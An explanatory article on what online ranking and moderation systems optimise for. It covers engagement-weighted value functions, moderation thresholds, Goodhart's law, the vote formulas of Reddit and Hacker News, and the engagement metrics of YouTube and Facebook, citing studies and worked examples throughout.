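# What online ranking and moderation systems optimise for: popularity, engagement, relevance, truth, significance and novelty

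## What ranking and moderation systems reward

A ranking system is software, or a voting rule, that decides the order in which people see items such as posts, videos, search results or scientific papers. Moderation covers decisions to remove, label or restrict items, or to show them to fewer people. Large websites need both because they hold far more than anyone can look at. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) puts the videos on YouTube alone at over 17,000 years of continuous viewing. The problem is much the same whether or not the reader has typed a query. *What's the Difference Between Search and Recommendation* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) classes search engines and social media feeds together as ranking algorithms that differ only in degree.

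To sort items, a system needs a number for each one, and designers choose what that number measures. They start from an objective, something they want more of, such as accurate posts or time spent on the site. Most objectives cannot be measured directly, so the software uses a proxy, a measurable substitute such as vote totals for quality or clicks for interest.

### How a feed is built

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs how commercial feeds work from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Nearly all of them follow the same sequence. Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation, a quick and fairly crude step, then cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, to around 500 that might interest the user. On a service built around following people, the candidates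 are mostly recent posts from accounts the user follows. Elsewhere, a small model that needs little computing power selects them, and engineers sometimes train it to imitate the larger model that does the scoring. The larger model then scores every candidate, and the software sorts them by score. Because each item is scored separately, five posts about one scandal can end up at the top, so a final step, re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole to spread them out. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from one author.

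The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists the same four stages and describes the result as the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals". What counts as an advantage depends on the scoring formula, the value function. In its general form it is a weighted sum:

score(user, item) = w₁ · P(action 1) + w₂ · P(action 2) + … + wₖ · P(action k)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this item, such as a click, a like or a reply, if the item appears in the feed. Each w is a fixed weight that sets how much that action counts. For actions measured by amount, such as playing time, the expected amount replaces the probability. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a leaked TikTok formula that adds the weighted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to the weighted expected playing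 time. The form is still in use. *SurvEval* (2026) combines separate predictions of clicks, watch time, likes and shares in a weighted sum, and X, formerly Twitter, describes its main feed in the same terms. A site that sorts by votes uses a simpler version, with counts of past votes instead of predictions.

The probabilities come from machine-learning models, which engineers train on past behaviour only to predict accurately. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reduces the prediction to one question: how did similar users engage with similar posts? The weights, not the predictions, determine how much a comment counts relative to a like. According to Milli and colleagues, employees usually choose the weights by hand, drawing on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which give a random share of users a changed version of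 the product.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when the predictions for a user stay the same. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it, while for post B the chances are 8% and 4%. With a weight of 1 on likes and 2 on comments, A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.16. If the weight on comments rises to 5, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.28. B ranks above A whenever a comment counts for more than four likes.

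Weights can also be negative, for actions that signal dislike, such as clicking "See Fewer Posts Like This". The sum usually includes terms that don't predict user actions, such as a penalty for the probability that a link leads to a page full of advertisements. A full ranking formula often has hundreds of such additions and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the write-up of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

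### Rival objectives and why each needs a proxy

Six objectives compete for a place in formulas of this kind: popularity, engagement, relevance, truth, significance and novelty.

Popularity is how many people voted for, shared or viewed an item. A server can count these exactly, but the total is still only a proxy for what most readers would favour. It covers only people who saw the item, and items near the top of the page get more viewers. Arcamona and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which exposure brings engagement and engagement brings more exposure, so the total also partly reflects early luck.

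Engagement means any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a reply or time spent looking. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains why platforms settled on it. A company may want revenue, satisfied users who return, or some civic benefit, but it can't use these goals directly to choose which of two posts to show someone, because nobody can trace the long-term effect of so small a decision. Engagement gives feedback on every post, so platforms use it as a proxy for their larger goals. Because the software has to rank posts before the user acts on them, it relies on predicted engagement.

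Relevance is how well an item matches what a particular person is looking for. People's behaviour only partly reveals what is relevant to them. Arcamona and colleagues give the example of two people who follow the same athlete, one for the sport and the other for the athlete's private life. Both like the same photograph, but the like does not show which interest led to it.

Platforms can't tell from click logs whether a post is accurate, so they rely on other people's judgements, or predictions of them, such as labels from outside fact-checkers, scores from paid raters and the reputation of the source. Cunningham and colleagues mention third-party misinformation labels at Facebook and a predicted label for "authoritative content" at YouTube. Any of these signals can be wrong about a given post, since respected outlets sometimes misreport and anonymous accounts are sometimes right.

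Significance, or how much it matters that people know something, may be even harder to measure. People disagree about it, and it often becomes clear only years later. Stand-ins include editors' choices, scientific citations, ratings of informativeness, and survey questions such as Facebook's "Is this kind of post good for the world?"

Novelty can mean either that a post is recent or that it says something new to the reader or the field, and the two are easy to confuse. A timestamp measures recency accurately, but an old joke reposted a minute ago also gets a new timestamp. Checking whether the content is new would require comparing it with everything already said, and software can only approximate that by looking for similar text or copied images.

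One company may pursue several of these goals at once. According to Arcamona and colleagues, some of whom work on Instagram's policies, the platform's Stories ranking favours close friends, Explore gives more weight to a post's popularity, and Reels relies partly on surveys about what people found entertaining.

### Six kinds of signal, four levels of objective

Cunningham and colleagues sort the measurements that platforms use into six kinds.

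| Signal | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A user's active choice to use the platform | Daily active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | A user's action on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality signal | A score for an item, the same whoever views it | Informativeness, toxicity, spam |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
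| User-level survey | A user's answer about the experience as a whole | A rating of today's visit to YouTube |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user will see later | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

Cunningham and colleagues count a like button as engagement rather than a control, because other users can see the like and it does not directly set what appears in the feed. A small share of users often produces most of the clicks and comments, whereas a platform can put a survey question to a random sample. Hardly any post has survey answers from the person about to see it, so engineers train a model to predict the answer and enter that prediction in the value function, as they would the probability of a click.

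Retention and user-level surveys can't enter the formula in this way because they describe a person, sometimes over a whole month, rather than a single post. A platform that wants to improve retention has to search for the weights on clicks, replies and other signals that lead more people to come back. Thorburn and colleagues name Google and LinkedIn as companies that have used software to search for such weights.

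Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective, so a quantity can be an objective in one part of a company and absent from another. A topline objective is a goal for a team or the whole company, such as revenue or the number of daily active users. A holdback objective is a quantity that a team must improve over six to twelve months, and the company measures it against a holdout group of users who did not receive the team's new features. The company uses a launch objective to decide whether a particular change goes live, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks. The lowest level is the value function objective, a term in the formula that scores posts, such as the predicted probability of a click.

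The sentence "the platform maximises comments" could mean that the chief executive has set a target for total comments this year, or that a team earns its bonus if its users end the year commenting more than the holdout group. It could also mean that engineers discard any change that lowers comments in a two-week test, or only that the predicted chance of a comment has a positive weight in the ranking. A company that doesn't value comments themselves might still give them a positive weight because it believes that people who receive replies come back the next day.

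Public arguments about platforms often confuse these levels. Arcamona and colleagues write that Instagram's goal in ranking is to create value for users rather than to keep them on the app as long as possible. That may well be an honest account of the topline objective, but the value function could still give predicted viewing time almost any weight. A critic who points to such a weight therefore has not shown the statement to be false.

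### Four posts in four orders

The posts and scores below are invented. Clicks are predicted probabilities in percent, and the other columns run from 0 to 100.

| Post | Clicks | Accuracy | Importance | Newness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour that the mayor has secretly sold the park | 30 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Test results showing lead in the tap water | 6 | 90 | 95 | 30 |
| Corrected bus timetable | 3 | 99 | 30 | 10 |
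| Eyewitness report of smoke at the harbour | 15 | 60 | 70 | 100 |

Each of the four posts comes first under a different measure. Sorting by clicks gives the order rumour, smoke, water, timetable, and sorting by accuracy reverses it. Sorting by importance gives water, smoke, rumour, timetable, and sorting by newness gives smoke, rumour, water, timetable.

A natural response is to combine the columns into one score, accuracy plus some weight times clicks. With a weight of 3, the rumour scores 100 and comes last, behind the smoke report at 105 and the other two at 108. With a weight of 4, it scores 130 and comes first. An engineer might think of that change in weight as modest. With equal weights, which look neutral, accuracy decides nearly the whole ranking, because the accuracy scores here span 89 points and the click scores span 27.

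Another option is to apply a moderation rule that removes any post with an accuracy score below 50, then sort the rest by clicks. This removes the rumour, however many people would have clicked on it, and puts the smoke report first. The table makes the job look easier than it is, because it already lists the accuracy of each post.

### The moderation threshold

Much moderation now begins with classifiers, models that estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, they determine what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a human reviewer. A classifier produces only a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the platform acts. A lower threshold catches more bad posts but also more harmless ones.

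Imagine 1,000,000 posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, break a rule, and two settings of the filter.

| | Strict filter | Cautious filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rule-breaking posts it catches | 90% | 50% |
| Share of good posts it removes by mistake | 5% | 0.1% |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Good posts removed | 49,500 | 990 |

About 85% of the posts the strict filter removes are good, because good posts outnumber bad ones 99 to 1 and even a small error rate therefore catches many of them. Moving from the cautious setting to the strict one removes 4,000 more bad posts and 48,510 more good ones, or roughly twelve good posts for each bad one. Someone who prefers the strict filter is therefore judging that leaving one bad post up does more than twelve times the harm of taking one good post down. That might be reasonable for threats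 of violence, but it probably isn't for mild rudeness. The ratio also depends on how common violations are. If 10% of posts broke the rule, the same move would remove only about 1.1 good posts for each bad one.

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of hate-speech filtering on text that mixes languages, expresses such a judgement as two error limits. The system may let through at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flag at most 10% of the others, and within those limits it sends as few posts as possible to human reviewers. The limit for hateful posts is tighter because the study treats missed hate as the more serious error. Both limits are percentages, so the number of errors they allow depends on how many posts of each kind there are. On the imaginary platform above, the system could miss 500 hateful posts and wrongly flag 99,000 others.

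*SLM-Mod* (2024) recommends cautious models when posts are removed automatically, because a mistake silences someone, and more aggressive ones when flagged posts go to moderators, who can clear a harmless comment. Platforms also change their thresholds for removal. The R Street Institute's *Meta's Bet on Decentralized Moderation Could Be Working* quotes Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as "requiring more confidence" that a post breaks its rules before removing it. Keller (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation*, finds that every stage of building and using a classifier involves such trade-offs, with safety on one side and free expression and fairness on the other.

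Downranking, showing an item lower or to fewer people without removing it, makes moderation part of ranking. The classifier's score is added to the value function with a negative weight. Downranking is not always gentler than removal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's simulation of a post spreading through reshares, cutting each person's chance of seeing the post by 10% hardly changed its total reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced the reach tenfold.

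### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics usually breaks down once the authorities use it to control events. *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities, gave the idea its popular wording: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In ranking, a proxy that tracked quality well enough while nobody acted on it may stop doing so once software sorts by it and authors write to score well on it.

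*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising for a proxy can fail to serve the goal. The mildest, called regressional, occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random error. The items with the highest proxy scores are then partly good and partly lucky, so choosing them still helps, but less than you would expect from their scores. For example, if the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal has three times the variance of the error, an item 4 points above average on the proxy is on average only 3 points above average on the goal.

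The extremal variety occurs when selection favours values so extreme that the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Ten minutes with an article may well indicate more interest than one minute, but six hours more likely indicates a forgotten browser tab. In the causal variety, the people running the system break the relationship themselves. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of enlarging the like button, which increases the number of likes without making anyone like anything more. The adversarial variety involves other people with their own aims, such as a publisher who learns that clicks bring readers and writes misleading headlines. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly legendary) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

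Mathematical work on Goodhart's law doesn't support the popular claim that targeting a measure always ruins it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which increasing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between proxy and goal occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, add a benign form. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, then as the cutoff rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the items above it approaches zero, but the average value of the goal keeps rising.

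In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, the discrepancy between the metric and the goal has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values occasionally occur, and the largest discrepancies tend to belong to the items that do worst on the goal. The average value of the items above the cutoff then falls towards zero as the cutoff rises. In one version, doubling the cutoff cuts the average to a quarter. A feed would behave this way if a few posts drew enormous engagement for reasons unrelated or opposed to their worth, because those posts would fill the top places. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common such tails are in real metrics.

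Milli and colleagues study how a designer should weight behaviours, such as clicks and likes, that are imperfect proxies for what users value. They consider each behaviour's faithfulness to value, meaning how much more likely it is on an item the user would value on reflection than on one the user wouldn't. They also consider how noisy the predictions of the behaviour are and how hard it is for producers to manipulate. Leaving manipulation aside, the best weight for the user is proportional to the behaviour's faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. If a like is three times as faithful as a click but its prediction has nine times the variance, the click should get three times the weight.

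Manipulation makes no difference to the user in their model. Two producers compete for the top place and put equal effort into inflating their numbers, so the ranking stays the same and only the producers are worse off. This result depends on both producers having the same costs. If a content farm could produce misleading headlines more cheaply than a newspaper, it would rise in the ranking, and the user would then have reason to care how easily each signal can be manipulated.

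## Reddit and Hacker News: ranking by votes

Reddit, founded in 2005, hosts hundreds of thousands of communities called subreddits, where users post links, pictures and text and vote each other's posts up or down. Hacker News, which the start-up investor Y Combinator opened in 2007, is a single list of links, mostly about technology. Its readers can vote stories up but not down. Both sites published their original ranking rules, which were simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator.

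### Votes and age

A plain count of votes would keep old posts on top, because they have had longer to collect votes. Reddit's "hot" score gives newer posts a head start. In the code that Reddit released, it amounts to:

hot = sign(u) · log₁₀(max(|u|, 1)) + t / 45,000

Here u is upvotes minus downvotes, sign(u) is +1, 0 or −1, and t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed moment in December 2005. Because of the logarithm, 10 net votes add 1 point, 100 add 2 and 1,000 add 3. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times as many net votes to rank equally with one posted 12.5 hours later. A day-old post needs about 83 times as many as a new one.

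The formula doesn't use the current time. All posts age at the same rate, so their order doesn't change with time alone, and the server only needs to recalculate a post's score when someone votes on it. *Deriving the Reddit Formula* (Miller, 2015) starts from expected-utility theory, which ranks options by their average benefit, and arrives at a very similar formula that also includes a logarithm. *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm*, part of the documentation for Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, gives a simpler reason for the logarithm, which is that votes attract more votes, so the first few should count more than later ones.

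That weighting gives the first few voters a lot of influence. Going from 1 net vote to 10 offsets the same 12.5 hours of a post's age as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Subtracting downvotes also hides disagreement, since a post with 1,000 upvotes and 990 downvotes scores the same as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes.

Hacker News divides votes by age instead. Two articles, *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) and *How Hacker News ranking algorithm works* (2015), explain the rule from the site's source code. With the commonly cited settings it is:

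score = (v − 1)^0.8 / (h + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Here v is the number of votes, including the submitter's automatic vote, which the formula subtracts, and h is the story's age in hours. The exponent 1.8, called "gravity" in the code, controls how fast stories sink. A story with 101 votes after four hours scores 1.58, barely more than the 1.52 scored by a story with 21 votes after one hour. The penalties include multiplying the score by 0.4 for posts without a link and by 0.3 for material the site classes as lightweight.

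Stories sink faster on Hacker News than on Reddit at first. To rank level with a new story, a two-hour-old story needs nearly five times as many votes on Hacker News and about 1.4 times as many on Reddit. After about ten hours, stories sink faster on Reddit.

### The "best" order for comments

Someone who opens a discussion late usually wants the best replies rather than the newest. Sorting by the share of positive votes would put a comment with one upvote and no downvotes at 100%, above a comment with 99 upvotes and one downvote. In 2009 Reddit adopted an order called "best", based on a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It treats the votes so far as a sample of how all readers would vote, and ranks each comment by the bottom of the range that plausibly contains the true share:

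lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The share of positive votes is p, the number of votes is n, and z sets how cautious the score is. At the usual 95% confidence, z is 1.96. A comment with ten positive votes out of ten then scores about 0.72, and one with ninety out of a hundred scores about 0.83, so the second ranks higher despite its ten downvotes. Reddit's released code used 80% confidence, where z is about 1.28 and the scores are 0.859 and 0.855, so the comment with ten votes ranks higher.

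The bound ignores a comment's age, but a new comment still starts near the bottom. With a single upvote it scores only 0.21 at 95% confidence. It needs more votes to rise, but most readers never scroll far enough to see it. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that the earliest comments therefore stay on top, the problem Reddit introduced this ranking to solve. Lemmy's documentation makes the same complaint and adds that the race to comment early rewards repetitive, spammy replies.

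*Comment ranking algorithms* (2020) compared the formulas of Reddit, Hacker News and YouTube in a simulation with 240 visitors spread over a day, a tenth of whom left comments of random quality. YouTube's formula did badly. However, the simulated voters tended to upvote great comments and downvote terrible ones regardless of how others had voted, which real voters do less reliably.

### From votes to predicted engagement

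Reddit stopped publishing its code in 2017, and its home feed has since moved away from the hot score. In 2018 the feed switched to a "Best" order for posts. This order at first used a post's votes and age and the time a user spent in each community, according to a Reddit announcement quoted by Social Media Today. It is unrelated to the Wilson bound. Reddit then replaced it in the mobile app with machine-learning models that personalise the feed. Adweek reported that the company also removed the sort controls from the home feed.

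The shared list of trending posts, r/popular, lost its place too. Chief executive Steve Huffman objects in Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* that the list really shows what the most active users like. heise online's *More personalization* quotes him as saying "r/popular sucks". *Reddit introduces For You feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how Reddit began splitting its app in October 2026 into a Following feed, for communities the user has joined, and a For You feed, for posts predicted to interest the user. For You is the first tab, but the app opens on whichever feed the user viewed last.

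On its July 2026 earnings call, Reddit (2026) named growth in daily users as its top priority and credited updated feed models with getting people to contribute more and visit more often. People still vote, but votes are now one of many kinds of behaviour that the home feed's models can learn from.

In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) estimated how a political news post's position affects the number of comments it receives, using data from Reddit's largest politics community when Reddit ranked posts by the hot score. Moehring recomputed the scores from the published code and compared neighbouring posts whose scores were almost equal. Such posts should be similar, so a jump in comments for the higher one is an effect of its position. Moving from second place to first raised the number of new comments by 43.6%.

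With that estimate and users' comment histories, Moehring modelled how people would respond to other rankings. Under a personalised feed built to maximise comments, users who already engaged with credible publishers kept doing so, while those who favoured less credible ones saw and discussed even more of them, which widened the gap between the two groups. A feed that maximised only engagement with credible publishers reduced total comments by 5.0%. A compromise between the two reduced them by only 2.0% and raised credible publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points. These are model predictions rather than live test results, and the credibility ratings apply to publishers, not individual articles. Still, a 2% loss of comments is small enough that a company could choose to accept it.

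Hacker News has changed less. Its FAQ still gives the basic rule as points divided by a power of the time since submission. According to the FAQ, rank is also affected by user flags, software that counters abuse and overheated arguments, and moderators' actions.

### When a majority is right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is a good guide to the truth. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of n voters (an odd number) independently chooses the correct one with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is

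P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so a large vote magnifies a common error just as strongly.

Upvotes fit these assumptions badly. Many posts have no correct answer, and an upvote can mean that the voter finds a post true, funny or good for their own side. Voters often haven't read what they are judging. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) followed 309 Reddit users for a year and found that they cast 73% of their votes on posts without first opening the content.

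Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy, because voters see the current total and earlier votes determine where the post appears. Even mild dependence makes a majority much less reliable. If every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.1, the vote share among 101 people varies as much as it would among about nine independent people. A majority of nine independent people, each right 60% of the time, is right only 73% of the time. Adding voters hardly helps, because at that correlation the vote share among a million people still varies as much as it would among about ten independent people.

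### Experiments on popularity and copying

The classic test is the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people to a website to listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants could not see other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in random order beside their counts, and in the second, the site sorted them by downloads.

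Showing download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, and sorting songs by downloads strengthened both effects. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52Metro, ranked 26th among the independent listeners, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some influence, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. In a later experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). Most songs then became more or less popular in line with their false ranks, although the very best eventually recovered.

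AI agents show a similar tendency. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) put 100 agents into each of ten worlds and let them select from 114 scientific papers. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all papers get equal attention and approaches 1 when one paper gets it all. It averaged 0.84 in the five worlds with social information and 0.75 in the five without. The average number of papers that at least one agent selected was 53 with social information and 75 without.

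Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how a single early vote affects later voting. On a news site resembling Reddit, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments one upvote or one downvote when they were posted and gave the rest no vote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment that had received the artificial upvote, and its final score was on average 25% higher. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it.

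The pattern differed on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger (2017), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, found that a random upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% but had no effect on comments. A random downvote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%. Voters copied earlier votes in both experiments, but which votes they copied and how strongly depended on the site and the kind of item.

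Voters might be influenced by an item's displayed score or by its position on the page. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, separated the two effects by randomising both. They asked 370 Americans to choose one of ten political news articles on each of four topics, and 204 of them also saw like and share counts. In that group, the top article received 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%, while the article with the most likes received 21% and the one with the fewest 7.2%. The counts alone predicted clicks better than position did, and better than how closely the article's politics matched the reader's. The researchers had exaggerated the differences between high and low counts to make them easier to notice, so ordinary counts may have less influence.

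In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues found a feedback loop between comments and rank on r/popular. They recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for eleven months from March 2022 and analysed a sample of 10,000. Comparing posts with similar histories, they estimated that receiving more than 11 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up by 10.6%, and that moving up at least one place raised its rate of new comments by 8.0%. A larger share of toxic or removed comments had no significant effect on whether a post moved up or down.

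Such loops also favour the people who click and vote most. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) studied a news list ranked by points in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Each click added one point to an article, and "highlighting" it, which stood in for liking or sharing, could add up to 100 more. People with more extreme views highlighted more, so their favourites rose and moderate readers then saw and clicked them more often. An experiment with human participants compared a neutral list with one that gave a large reward for highlighting and ranked articles separately for left, centre and right. The second list made people's reading more extreme and more polarised. Because the experiment changed both features together, only the paper's simulations can separate their effects. The experiment also measured only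 what people read, not whether their beliefs changed.

Early advantages can help authors as well as posts. Bluesky, a social network, lets outsiders run their own feeds, and *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 of these feeds. In a third of the sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts a feed had never returned before did worse with the same text, and none of the 304 other features in the audit explained the gap.

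### Repairs and their costs

Some sites weigh votes by who cast them. LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives more weight to votes from users with a high reputation, and Community Notes on X looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Other fixes count everyone's vote equally but change what happens to the votes or to the posts.

Sites can rank posts by votes per view. A post with 50 upvotes from 5,000 viewers scores 1%, so it ranks below a post with 8 upvotes from 100 viewers, which scores 8%. Posts with very few views need an adjustment, because one upvote from two viewers would otherwise score 50%. If the site adds 100 imaginary views and 2 imaginary upvotes to every post, the three scores become 1.0%, 5.0% and 2.9%. For sites that don't record views, Miller's *Ranking News Items With Upvotes* estimates the share of users who have seen a story as 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the story's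 age and λ is how often people reload the page.

Dividing votes by views removes much of the advantage of having been on top, but the site has to show readers untested posts, many of them poor. This method also favours posts people can judge at a glance. A joke may win a vote from every tenth viewer in two seconds, while most people who open a long article leave before deciding whether it deserves one. Fake votes also have more effect, since five of them can greatly change the vote rate of a post that only fifty people have seen.

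Ranking by votes per view doesn't stop voters from copying earlier votes. The natural remedy is to hide the totals. Hacker News shows a comment's points only to its author, and Reddit lets communities hide comment scores for a while after posting. Without scores, readers lose a quick hint about what others found useful, though they can still partly infer the totals from the order of comments on the page.

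Hacker News also gives overlooked stories a second chance. New submissions arrive faster than readers look at them, so a good one can vanish after a vote or two. Moderators and a few volunteer reviewers search through the submissions and put promising ones into a pool. Software then picks some at random and places them on the lower part of the front page. If nobody votes for a story there, it drops off within an hour or so. This makes the front page less purely a result of readers' choices. The site also adjusts the displayed time of rescued stories, so readers can't easily tell how old they are.

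Moderators' judgement is the largest departure from vote counting on Hacker News. The site's guidelines define a suitable story as "anything that gratifies one's intellectual curiosity" and exclude most politics, crime and celebrity news, much of which would get many votes. Moderators push down stories that depend on outrage for their appeal, and can lift a penalty when the software has ranked a good discussion too low. In 2013 the programmer Ken Shirriff reconstructed the scores and found that about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of second-page stories carried some penalty.

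People outside the moderation team cannot check its judgements about curiosity the way they can check a vote total, and Hacker News publishes no log of these decisions. Y Combinator has also invested in many of the companies that people discuss there. The moderators say they intervene less than usual when a story criticises one of these companies, but readers have to take this on trust. The method is also hard to copy on a larger site. A few paid moderators can read one front page a day, whereas Reddit leaves most such decisions to volunteers, who set different rules in each community.

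## Facebook and YouTube: ranking by predicted engagement and the corrections to it

Facebook and YouTube have relied on predicted engagement for more than a decade, longer than Reddit has, and both have repeatedly changed which actions count and by how much. Most of the detail about Facebook comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. YouTube has had no comparable leak, so what is known about its history comes mainly from what the company chose to publish.

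### From clicks to watch time to survey answers

When YouTube began recommending videos in 2008, it ranked them by popularity on a single "Trending" page, and few people watched them. It moved on to personal recommendations, with clicks as a main signal, but by 2011 it had noticed that clicks were a poor measure of whether viewers found what they wanted. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The viewer clicks on a promising title, finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, and keeps trying other videos. Each attempt adds a click, so a failed search scores higher by this measure than a successful one.

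In 2012 YouTube added to its ranking watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube reported higher retention in the long run.

Watch time is also a flawed measure, and Goodrow gives the example of nights spent watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings everyone else would give, and engineers test it against survey answers withheld from its training. YouTube can also weight a signal differently for different people. If someone shares every video, including ones they rate one star, their shares count for little. Fortune (2019) dates the shift in recommendations towards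 "satisfaction" to 2016 and describes two later company metrics, total time on site and "quality watch time".

Viewers can be satisfied with a video that misinforms them. Goodrow concedes that some people would happily give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, YouTube therefore also uses paid evaluators, who assess whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise it needs and what reputation the speaker and channel have. A model trained on their answers scores all videos, and a high score raises a video's rank on these topics.

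### Meaningful social interactions

Facebook also used surveys early on. According to Facebook's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016), the News Feed combined the probability that a user would act on a post with the probability that they would want to see it near the top. During 2017, comments, likes and reshares declined and people wrote fewer posts of their own, and a data scientist later admitted that the company "never really figured out why".

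In January 2018 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. The public reason was research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second reason in the documents, the fear that people would eventually stop using the site.

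MSI gave each interaction a number of points. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists the values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP earned 30 points. A comment needed at least five different words or symbols to count as significant. Facebook could then multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people were connected only through a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

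Staff produced this scale in little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some posts had been given extra likes or comments to estimate how much more people would post as a result. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what made them post more. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the documents do not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

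The score ignores whether a comment is friendly or hostile, so an insult of five words counts as much as five words of congratulation. Suppose a holiday photo receives 40 likes and 2 long comments, for 100 points, while a political post receives 5 likes, 10 angry faces and 6 long comments, for 235 points. If the people arguing over the political post are friends, it keeps all 235 points and ranks above the photo. If they are all strangers, its score falls to 70.5 and it ranks below the photo.

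By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked, slowing the fall in comments and raising the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 research note that Metz read lists time spent viewing the News Feed among the gains. In India the new ranking reduced daily use on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

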